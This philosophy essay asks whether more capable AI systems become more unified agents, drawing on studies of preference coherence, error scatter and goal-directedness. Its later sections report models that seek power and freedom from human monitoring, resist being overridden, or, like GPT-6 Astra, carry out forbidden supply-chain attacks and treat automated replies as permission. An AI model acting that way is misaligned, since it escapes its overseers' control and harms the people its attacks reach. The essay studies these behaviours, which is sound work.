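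Coleman (2023), in *Threshold Constitutivism and Social Kinds*, defends thresholds against Lindeman's argument about spouses. She sets aside Lindeman's other criticism because she thinks it matters only to constitutivists who hope to explain norms in general. In her view, Lindeman has confused being a spouse with being a life partner, which roughly means sharing a home, money, affection or sex with someone over a long period. Life partners are subject to norms, and someone who falls far enough short of them stops being a life partner. Being a spouse, she argues, is just a legal status, so it has no norms of its own and no threshold.

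Coleman allows that there could be kinds with norms but no threshold, because people can write the membership rules for social kinds however they like. Suppose we sold medical licences to anyone who could pay, as we do fishing licences, and never took them away. We couldn't then tell a useless doctor that she would stop being a doctor unless she improved. Coleman says we should change the licensing rules to require some minimum skill, and that the threshold view would then explain why doctors should comply with the norms. There are also bad kinds, such as licensed tormentors whose job is to cause pointless pain, but nobody should comply with their norms anyway.

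Coleman's distinction between spouses and life partners doesn't easily account for a man who left his wife three years ago but never divorced her. Most of us would call him a terrible husband. On her view, we can't be criticizing him as a spouse, because there are no norms for spouses, or as a life partner, because he no longer is one. She could say that he broke a promise or that he was a bad partner before he left. Both may be true, but we also seem to be criticizing him for the kind of husband he is now.

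The reply about doctors is more convincing, but it doesn't help much with AI. Refusing someone a medical licence can stop her from treating patients, but defining "agent" to exclude a paperclip maximizer won't stop it from making paperclips. Coleman also thinks that only social kinds can lack thresholds. So unless *agent* is a social kind, a powerful system that met none of the standards would, on her view, not be bound by them.

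Lindeman suggests that constitutivists should look at a thing's history to decide what kind of thing it is. A malformed heart that can't pump blood is still a heart because pumping blood is part of the history of hearts. A water pump has no such history, so it isn't a heart even if it could pump blood. Likewise, something is a house because its builders chose its form to give people shelter, even if it gives them very little.

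She admits that constitutivists still have to work out such an account for agents. If they did, a powerful system that met none of the standards might be an agent that failed completely, depending on its origin. Suppose one team tried to build an artificial agent, another wanted only a program to run a paperclip factory, and they happened to write the same code. The first team's system could be a defective agent and the second team's an excellent factory controller, though they would behave identically. This is less strange than it sounds, because history matters in a similar way for banknotes, where even a perfect copy is a forgery if the wrong people printed it.

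A powerful system may not be able to fail every standard, though. Smith points out that every action combines a desire with a belief about how to satisfy it. Even the man who eats the unhealthy dish succeeds in using his knife and fork to eat it. Anything that acts therefore meets one standard of practical reason to some extent, and if the fish meets it, so does the maximizer. On Smith's theory, the standards of knowledge and of getting what one wants clearly bind the maximizer. Only a more demanding theory, such as Korsgaard's, could exempt it from the standards of agency altogether.

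### Two ways to escape a norm

Even if the standards apply to a system, we can ask whether they have any authority over it. Hanson separates these questions by distinguishing two ways to escape a norm. Suppose you're playing chess and ought to move your queen, but you get a phone call and never return to the game. You haven't complied with the norm, but you haven't broken it either, because you left the game. Hanson calls this *sidestepping*, and calls a norm we can sidestep *jurisdictionally* escapable.

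The other kind of escape is like wearing flip-flops to a formal dinner where etiquette forbids them. The rule still applies to you, and you have broken it. But you may not have done anything wrong in a way that matters, because rules of etiquette arguably have no force of their own. Hanson calls norms like this *normatively* escapable.

A system below the threshold for agency escapes agency's standards because they don't apply to it. Hanson thinks Enoch's shmagency objection is sometimes about this kind of escape and sometimes about the other kind. When the objection is about whether the standards apply, Ferrero's reply that we can't get outside agency is the right kind of answer, but it doesn't apply to a planner that was never an agent.

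If the objection is about force, Hanson thinks Enoch relies too much on chess. We may have no reason to checkmate an opponent when we don't care about the game, but it doesn't follow that every norm that comes with an activity lacks force in this way. She thinks the force of some of these norms could be a brute fact.

Silverstein wants more of an explanation than this. A knife made of cotton is a defective knife, but that alone gives nobody a reason to make knives out of steel. He also says that he isn't criticizing his wife when he judges that she would be a terrible assassin. Calling the maximizer a defective agent might not be a criticism either. He proposes that reasons for action just are the considerations that figure in successful practical reasoning. A system that reasons about what to do would then have reasons whether or not it cared about being an agent. But which reasons it had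 would depend on what practical reasoning aims at. If the aim is self-understanding, as Velleman thinks, the maximizer might well have reason to make paperclips.

Greater capability could make the first kind of escape harder. On Smith's view, a system that came to understand harm would, unlike a shark, be subject to the prohibition on causing it. But capability wouldn't give a norm force it lacked, just as a guest's expertise in etiquette doesn't make the rule about flip-flops matter more. And even when a norm applies and has force, an agent can break it without sidestepping it, as a chess player does when she should move her queen but stays in the game and moves her knight.

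## Whether more capable AI systems are becoming more unified

Step 3 of the six-step argument is that more capable systems are more fully agents. If agency is only skill at prediction and planning, this hardly needs testing. On Korsgaard's or Velleman's theory, it is a claim about how AI systems develop, and it could be false. Several researchers have run experiments on language models that measure things we would expect a self-constituted agent to have, such as preferences that don't contradict one another, though they weren't trying to measure self-constitution.

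They also need a stand-in for capability, and most use the model's size or its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Most of the models they tested came out before mid-2025, and the best current models are far more capable, so the trends matter more than the scores.

### Preferences that fit together

Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will always prefer another drink to the one she has. Avoiding such cycles is roughly the minimum requirement for a unified agent.

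In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from being given a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and made it choose one by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first, and recorded how often it chose each outcome.

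Cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, became much rarer as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of all sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with a quarter if a model answered by tossing a coin. The more capable models also had firmer preferences.

The researchers then checked whether one ranking could explain all of a model's choices. They assumed that each outcome has an average worth to the model, μ, and that its worth varies around that average with variance σ<sup>2</sup>. The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is then:

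P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>))

Here Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If *x* is worth 1 on average, *y* is worth 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. The formula predicted larger models' choices more accurately, so those models behaved more as if they had a single ranking.

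Larger models were also more consistent about uncertain outcomes, valuing a gamble at closer to the average value of its possible outcomes. The value they gave intermediate steps more closely matched the value of the outcomes those steps were likely to lead to. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

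This is the best evidence for step 3, at least if unity doesn't require much, but part of the consistency may come from the method. Suppose a model always answers "A" when it finds two outcomes hard to compare. Its choice flips when the order of the outcomes is reversed, but averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent, which counts as consistent. Averaging can therefore make a model look more unified than it is.

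The trend could also arise because models trained on more text, and retaining more of it, have more knowledge of what people generally prefer. Such a model could reproduce a typical person's ranking without having one of its own, much as a good actor can play a miser. The researchers did find information about the rankings in the models' internal states, and could read it more accurately in larger models. So the rankings aren't only patterns in the answers, but a model's knowledge of what people prefer would also be in its internal states.

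### Consistent today, inconsistent next year

Korsgaard and Petersen both care about unity over time, and one result in *Utility Engineering* is evidence against more capable systems being more unified in this way. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and some other amount in one to sixty months, to measure how fast the value of money fell as the delay grew. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted larger models' answers better than smaller models' answers.

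Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future. But hyperbolic discounting is also well known to lead people to change their minds as time passes. Suppose someone divides the value of any sum by 1 + 0.5*t*, where *t* is the delay in months. She takes $1,000 today over $1,300 in a month, because the larger sum is now worth only about $867 to her. If both payments are delayed by a year, she prefers to wait for the larger one, since $1,300 in thirteen months is worth about $173 to her and $1,000 in twelve months only about $143. When the year is up, she will take the $1,000 after all. If she discounted *exponentially*, with value falling by the same proportion each month, she would never reverse her choice.

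She is a milder version of Hortense, who on Tuesdays cancels the operations she has booked. If larger models do discount this way, then models become more consistent at any one moment as they grow, but less able to rely on their own later cooperation. The researchers asked about money now versus money later but did not repeat the question a year later, so they did not observe a reversal of preference. People also discount hyperbolically, and the models may simply have learned to do so from human writing.

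Another result suggests that larger models are more attached to their present values. The researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped. Larger models tended to give lower rankings to futures in which a strong preference had flipped. This resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity, but the evidence comes only from answers to questions, and the researchers say it doesn't show current models actively resisting changes to their values. A constitutivist could count such attachment as a step towards unity, though a paperclip maximizer would also be attached to its goal.

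The rankings of different models also become more alike as the models become more capable. The preferences they share are not very close to what an ideal agent would want, however, so this convergence does little to help Smith's case. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers suspect that models agree because companies train them on much the same text.

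One finding fits Smith's theory better. More capable models tended to place less value on outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion, which is a very clear case of interfering with people. But companies train their models to be harmless, and those with more capable models may also have put more effort into that training. Some of the capable models in the study still ranked such outcomes fairly high.

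### Whether errors share a direction

A model can have consistent preferences and still act inconsistently. When a model does something its makers didn't want, it may be pursuing some other goal, or it may just be acting incoherently.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, mostly a project of the AI company Anthropic's fellowship programme, try to separate these possibilities by splitting errors into *bias* and *variance*. Suppose we weigh the same bag of flour four times on each of two kitchen scales. The first is out by +3, +3, +3 and +3 grams, and the second by +3, −3, +3 and −3. The mean squared error is 9 in both cases. On the first scale, the average error is 3, so all of the error is bias. On the second, the average is 0 and all of the error is variance. In general:

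error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

The first scale's error-incoherence is 0 and the second's is 1. A third scale with errors of +2, 0, +2 and 0 has an average error of 1, so its squared bias is 1, its variance is 1 and its error-incoherence is one half. It is much more accurate than the first scale but also more incoherent, because error-incoherence measures only the share of the error that comes from variance.

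A superintelligent paperclip maximizer meant to run a hospital would fail in the same direction every time, so its errors would be nearly all bias. Jeremy, the student in Korsgaard's example who sets out to study and ends up with a headache, would fail differently each afternoon.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as how it would react to being disconnected. In all of these tasks, the models' errors were more scattered on questions they reasoned about for longer. When asked one question about disconnection repeatedly, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

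Longer reasoning could simply be a sign of harder questions, so for each question the researchers compared the attempts with more reasoning than usual to those with less. Accuracy was about the same, but errors in the longer attempts were considerably more scattered. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that a short argument may make only one or two of the answers to a question look plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them. In that case the scatter would come from the questions, and we would learn nothing from it about the models.

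Step 3 depends on size, and the results on size are mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became less scattered on easy questions. But on the hardest questions, their errors became more scattered or stayed about the same, a trend the researchers call noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. They take this to suggest that a network learns what its target is before it learns to move towards it consistently. They predict that advanced systems' failures on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

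*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, by the blogger RobertM, objects that in most of the experiments on model size, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. One of the researchers correctly replied that two of the three main comparisons show incoherence rising with intelligence, but one of those is the exercise with the mathematical surface and the other is a survey of people's impressions. The third, which used real language models on real questions, had mixed results. The same researcher's more careful claim, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less scattered, seems right.

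RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence". A system whose errors were tiny but almost entirely variance would count as highly incoherent, yet it could still carry out its plans very well. One of the researchers conceded that the word had confused people and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. A commenter adds that the best strategy in a game like rock, paper, scissors is to vary one's moves at random, so variation can be a sign of skill.

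The difficulty for a constitutivist is that a model's errors can vary even when its aim stays the same. An archer with shaky hands misses on every side of the target, though she aims at the middle each time. If a model's errors vary for a similar reason, the variance is evidence about its skill, not its unity. The variance would count against unity if the model aimed at something different each time, as Jeremy does. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

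In the survey, one group ranked AI models, animals, organisations and famous humans by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that the first group thought more intelligent seemed less coherent to the second. A commenter on RobertM's post suggests that the survey's questions conflated two kinds of coherence. A thing can be coherent because it has a simple, definite goal, and in this sense a thermostat is more coherent than Google. It can also be coherent because its parts don't work against one another. The commenter's example of incoherence in the second sense is a person who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment, never learning from her record.

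Korsgaard means the second. A thermostat has no parts that could conflict, so its steadiness isn't an achievement. People and companies have more projects than thermostats do, and those projects can conflict in more ways. As AI systems become more capable, they too may have more to unify, so a system could get better at unifying itself and still look less unified from outside.

### Using one's abilities for a given end

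In Smith's theory, an ideal agent has certain capacities to the highest degree and also exercises them. Most tests of AI systems can't tell a model that lacks an ability from one that has it and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it like this:

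goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) / (result with full use of abilities − result of random choices)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several simulated blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are unreliable, so it should take several. Suppose choosing two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model would reach 17 cm if it measured as well as it can. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model with poor measuring skills can still score 1 by making full use of them.

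The researchers first gave each model the parts of the task separately, to estimate how well it would do on the whole task if it fully used its abilities. They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, on four tasks with three to five blocks. No model clearly made full use of its abilities on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score.

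Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then added, "However, for now, I'll proceed". It then built a poor tower. We would call this weakness of will in a person, because she would be failing to do something she judged she ought to do and was able to do. Smith's man who eats the unhealthy dish has the same fault.

The model may not share this fault. Everitt and colleagues point out that companies train models to finish quickly and keep their answers short. A model may therefore be giving up accurate measurements for speed, as a sensible person might when stacking toy blocks. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, though, it fell well short of what it could have done.

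Goal-directedness did not simply increase with ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building a specified tower, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable in each of them. This counts against treating capability and agency as the same thing, even by Smith's standard, since a model can have a capacity and be bad at using it.

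Newer models are evidently much better at keeping to a task. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which models were given only an objective: to take control of part of a simulated company's computer network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and half of those runs took more than 42 hours. The later GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time, usually much faster, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to AISI, the two successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and repaired their own tools.

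Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, no system could have done this if it lost track of its goal every few hours. A constitutivist can say that these models conform well to the instrumental principle. But AISI chose their goal, and both models would presumably have pursued a different one just as persistently.

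### Saying one thing and choosing another

Velleman's standard is harder to test. To meet it, a model would have to understand itself, and its actions would have to come partly from the aim of making sense to itself. Some of the same experiments provide weak evidence about whether models understand themselves.

GPT-4o's choices imply that it values lives in some countries far above lives in others, but Mazeika and colleagues say that it may deny this if asked outright. The denial may be a polite response learned in training. If it is sincere, the model is wrong about its own values, though few people could state their own exchange rates between lives either. The results from open-ended questions are slightly more encouraging, because the largest models' choices there matched their rankings more often than not. However, this shows only that two kinds of behaviour agree, which could happen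 without the model knowing anything about its own habits.

We could also read a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working out an answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark about taking more measurements was accurate but didn't change what it did next. In other cases, the chain of thought may leave out what causes the model's behavior. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI concludes from its own tests that auditors need to develop methods beyond examining the chain of thought.

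To test the second part of Velleman's standard, we would want to change a model's picture of itself and see whether its behavior changed to match. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, did roughly the reverse by changing how a model behaved in a narrow area and then asking it what sort of agent it was.

### Teaching a model to be good

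They began with Mistral 7B, a small model they had trained only to be helpful, and wrote four *constitutions* for it. These are lists of principles, unrelated to Korsgaard's use of the word. One was consequentialist, one was Kantian and one drew on Aristotle's account of the virtues. The fourth required the model to accept the authority of humans and serve their good.

A second model used a constitution to criticise and rewrite answers to harmful requests, such as a question about the best time of day to rob a shop. The researchers then trained the small model on the rewritten answers. Each version's training set had 1,000 examples, half of them about being helpful. For some versions, the other half came from a single category of harm, either harassment or illegal acts.

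Even these narrowly trained versions behaved more safely in general, including on kinds of harm that the researchers had filtered out of the training. They also adopted the ethical outlook behind their training. A version trained on consequentialist answers about just one category was significantly more likely to endorse consequentialist statements about ethics than Kantian ones.

So a model can learn a standard from a few cases and extend it to others, as we would hope if good agency were a single thing one could learn. The researchers instead explain this by saying that a model learns to imitate many characters while learning to predict text, and that further training picks out one of them. This partly resembles Velleman's idea that agents do what makes sense given who they take themselves to be. But a novelist can also work out what a character would do next without trying to understand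 herself.

The differences between the four versions matter more for step 3. All four were built on the same small model, so they had roughly the same capability, but they ended up with different ethical views. If the standards of agency were shaping their views, we might have expected those views to converge. They did converge on refusing harmful requests, but any reasonable ethical theory forbids helping a robber. A constitutivist could fairly say that a model this small is hardly an agent, and that any convergence should show up in far more capable systems.

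In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) gave the Aristotelian constitution a harder test. This constitution tells a model to pursue excellence in ways that suit its particular abilities, with honesty, temperance and justice, and calls for autonomy and a sense of its own worth. They compared it with a general "helpful and harmless" constitution and with a *subordinate* one, based on Aristotle's notorious remarks about natural slaves. They used Mistral 7B again and replicated the main results on two larger models.

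The more the researchers trained a model to be virtuous, the better it became at refusing to help with weapons, misinformation and other harmful things. It also became more inclined to seek power and new abilities, to want freedom from human monitoring, and to refuse to back down. It showed these tendencies in simulated work as well as in its answers to questions. The subordinate models showed them least and were the easiest to misuse.

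The subordinate model is a lot like Harriet, who settles every important question by asking Emma. Harriet is harmless as long as Emma is, but someone worse than Emma could do great harm through her. By Korsgaard's standard, the virtuous model is trying to be a better agent than the subordinate one, and a better agent would want a justification before letting anyone override its considered judgement. On Smith's theory too, an ideal agent wants to keep its capacities in working order, so it has its own reason to object to being switched off. Smith can add that an ideal agent must also not interfere with other people, which is similar to the constitution's demand for justice. In these experiments, that demand didn't stop the models from wanting more power.

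We shouldn't infer that virtue itself has this effect. The constitution explicitly mentions autonomy and self-worth, and the researchers trained some versions directly on rewritten answers to questions about power and oversight, so those versions were more or less taught the attitudes. A constitution that put more weight on humility might have produced a different model. In both papers, the model changed because it was trained towards a standard that somebody else had written. Neither paper gives us reason to think that a model would arrive at the standard by becoming more capable.

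### A more capable model outside its limits

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are convenient models for comparing conduct because OpenAI makes both and Astra is clearly more capable. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations Astra attacked unauthorized targets more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The attacks involved tampering with software that other people would later use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block this kind of activity. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say exactly what was allowed, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

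Part of the gap may be due to skill, since a model that tries to complete an attack and fails doesn't add to the percentage, and Sol is the worse hacker. But AISI found that Astra took more of the steps that lead up to an attack, such as deceiving developers with fake identities, so the difference probably isn't all skill. AISI says the main limitation is that a model may behave differently if it notices it is in a simulation.

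OpenAI's tests suggest the opposite. OpenAI says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI, too, warns that models may notice when someone is testing them. Both sets of results could be accurate. A model rarely has much to gain by leaving its task in ordinary coding, whereas a hacking exercise rewards the skills it would use to exceed its scope. If so, Astra behaves better in ordinary work but worse under a particular temptation, which sounds like Korsgaard's oligarch, whose restraint lasts until a desire is strong enough.

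Neither set of results, however, measures agency, because obeying instructions is not one of its constitutive standards. Harriet obeys perfectly but governs herself badly, and a soldier who refuses to fire on civilians may be acting with more integrity than he has ever shown. A model that ignored its limits because it had a different goal, and pursued that goal without hesitation, could be highly unified, and its unity would make its conduct alarming.

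Breaking a limit that it had itself accepted would count against Astra's unity. According to the report, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

On Berdini's view, asking permission is part of answering to other people for what one does, so Astra took part in that practice more fully than Sol did. But it then treated permission as given when nobody had given it. People do this too, for instance when they email the boss late on a Friday and take silence as consent. They know the rule applies to them, and they get around it in a way that lets them feel they have kept it. If Astra did something like this, it was divided in a way that a model with no interest in permission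 could not be. But Astra may have learned only that competent assistants ask before doing anything drastic, and asked as a formality.

### What consistent behaviour leaves open

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success at a task is weaker evidence of good goals in a more capable system, because a system with bad goals may find it useful to behave well. Consistent behavior is likewise weaker evidence of unity in a more capable system, because a system with the goal of being trusted would have good reason to appear consistent.

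Suppose three systems rank the 500 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* identically and without cycles. The first has a fixed ranking that it has never examined. The second reproduces what a typical person would say. The third found that two things it cared about conflicted, resolved the conflict using a principle it was prepared to apply elsewhere, and has kept to that principle since. All three would get the same score, but only the third has constituted itself in Korsgaard's sense.

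A better experiment would give a system two aims that can't both be met, ask it for a principle to decide between them, and later put it in situations where keeping to the principle requires it to give up something it otherwise pursues. A unified agent would keep to the principle, or revise it for a reason that it then applied to other cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro would have failed an easy version of this test when it decided not to take the extra measurements.

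A good planner could pass the test by working out what the experimenters hoped to see, so we would also need to look inside it. If researchers could find where the system represents its principle, and removing that representation changed its conduct, the principle was at least helping to produce that conduct. A paperclip maximizer might pass this test too, if its principle was to settle every conflict in favour of paperclips. The experimenters would then have to test whether the system could give up the principle for a reason unrelated to paperclips. None of the experiments on preferences, errors or goal-directedness was designed to test this.
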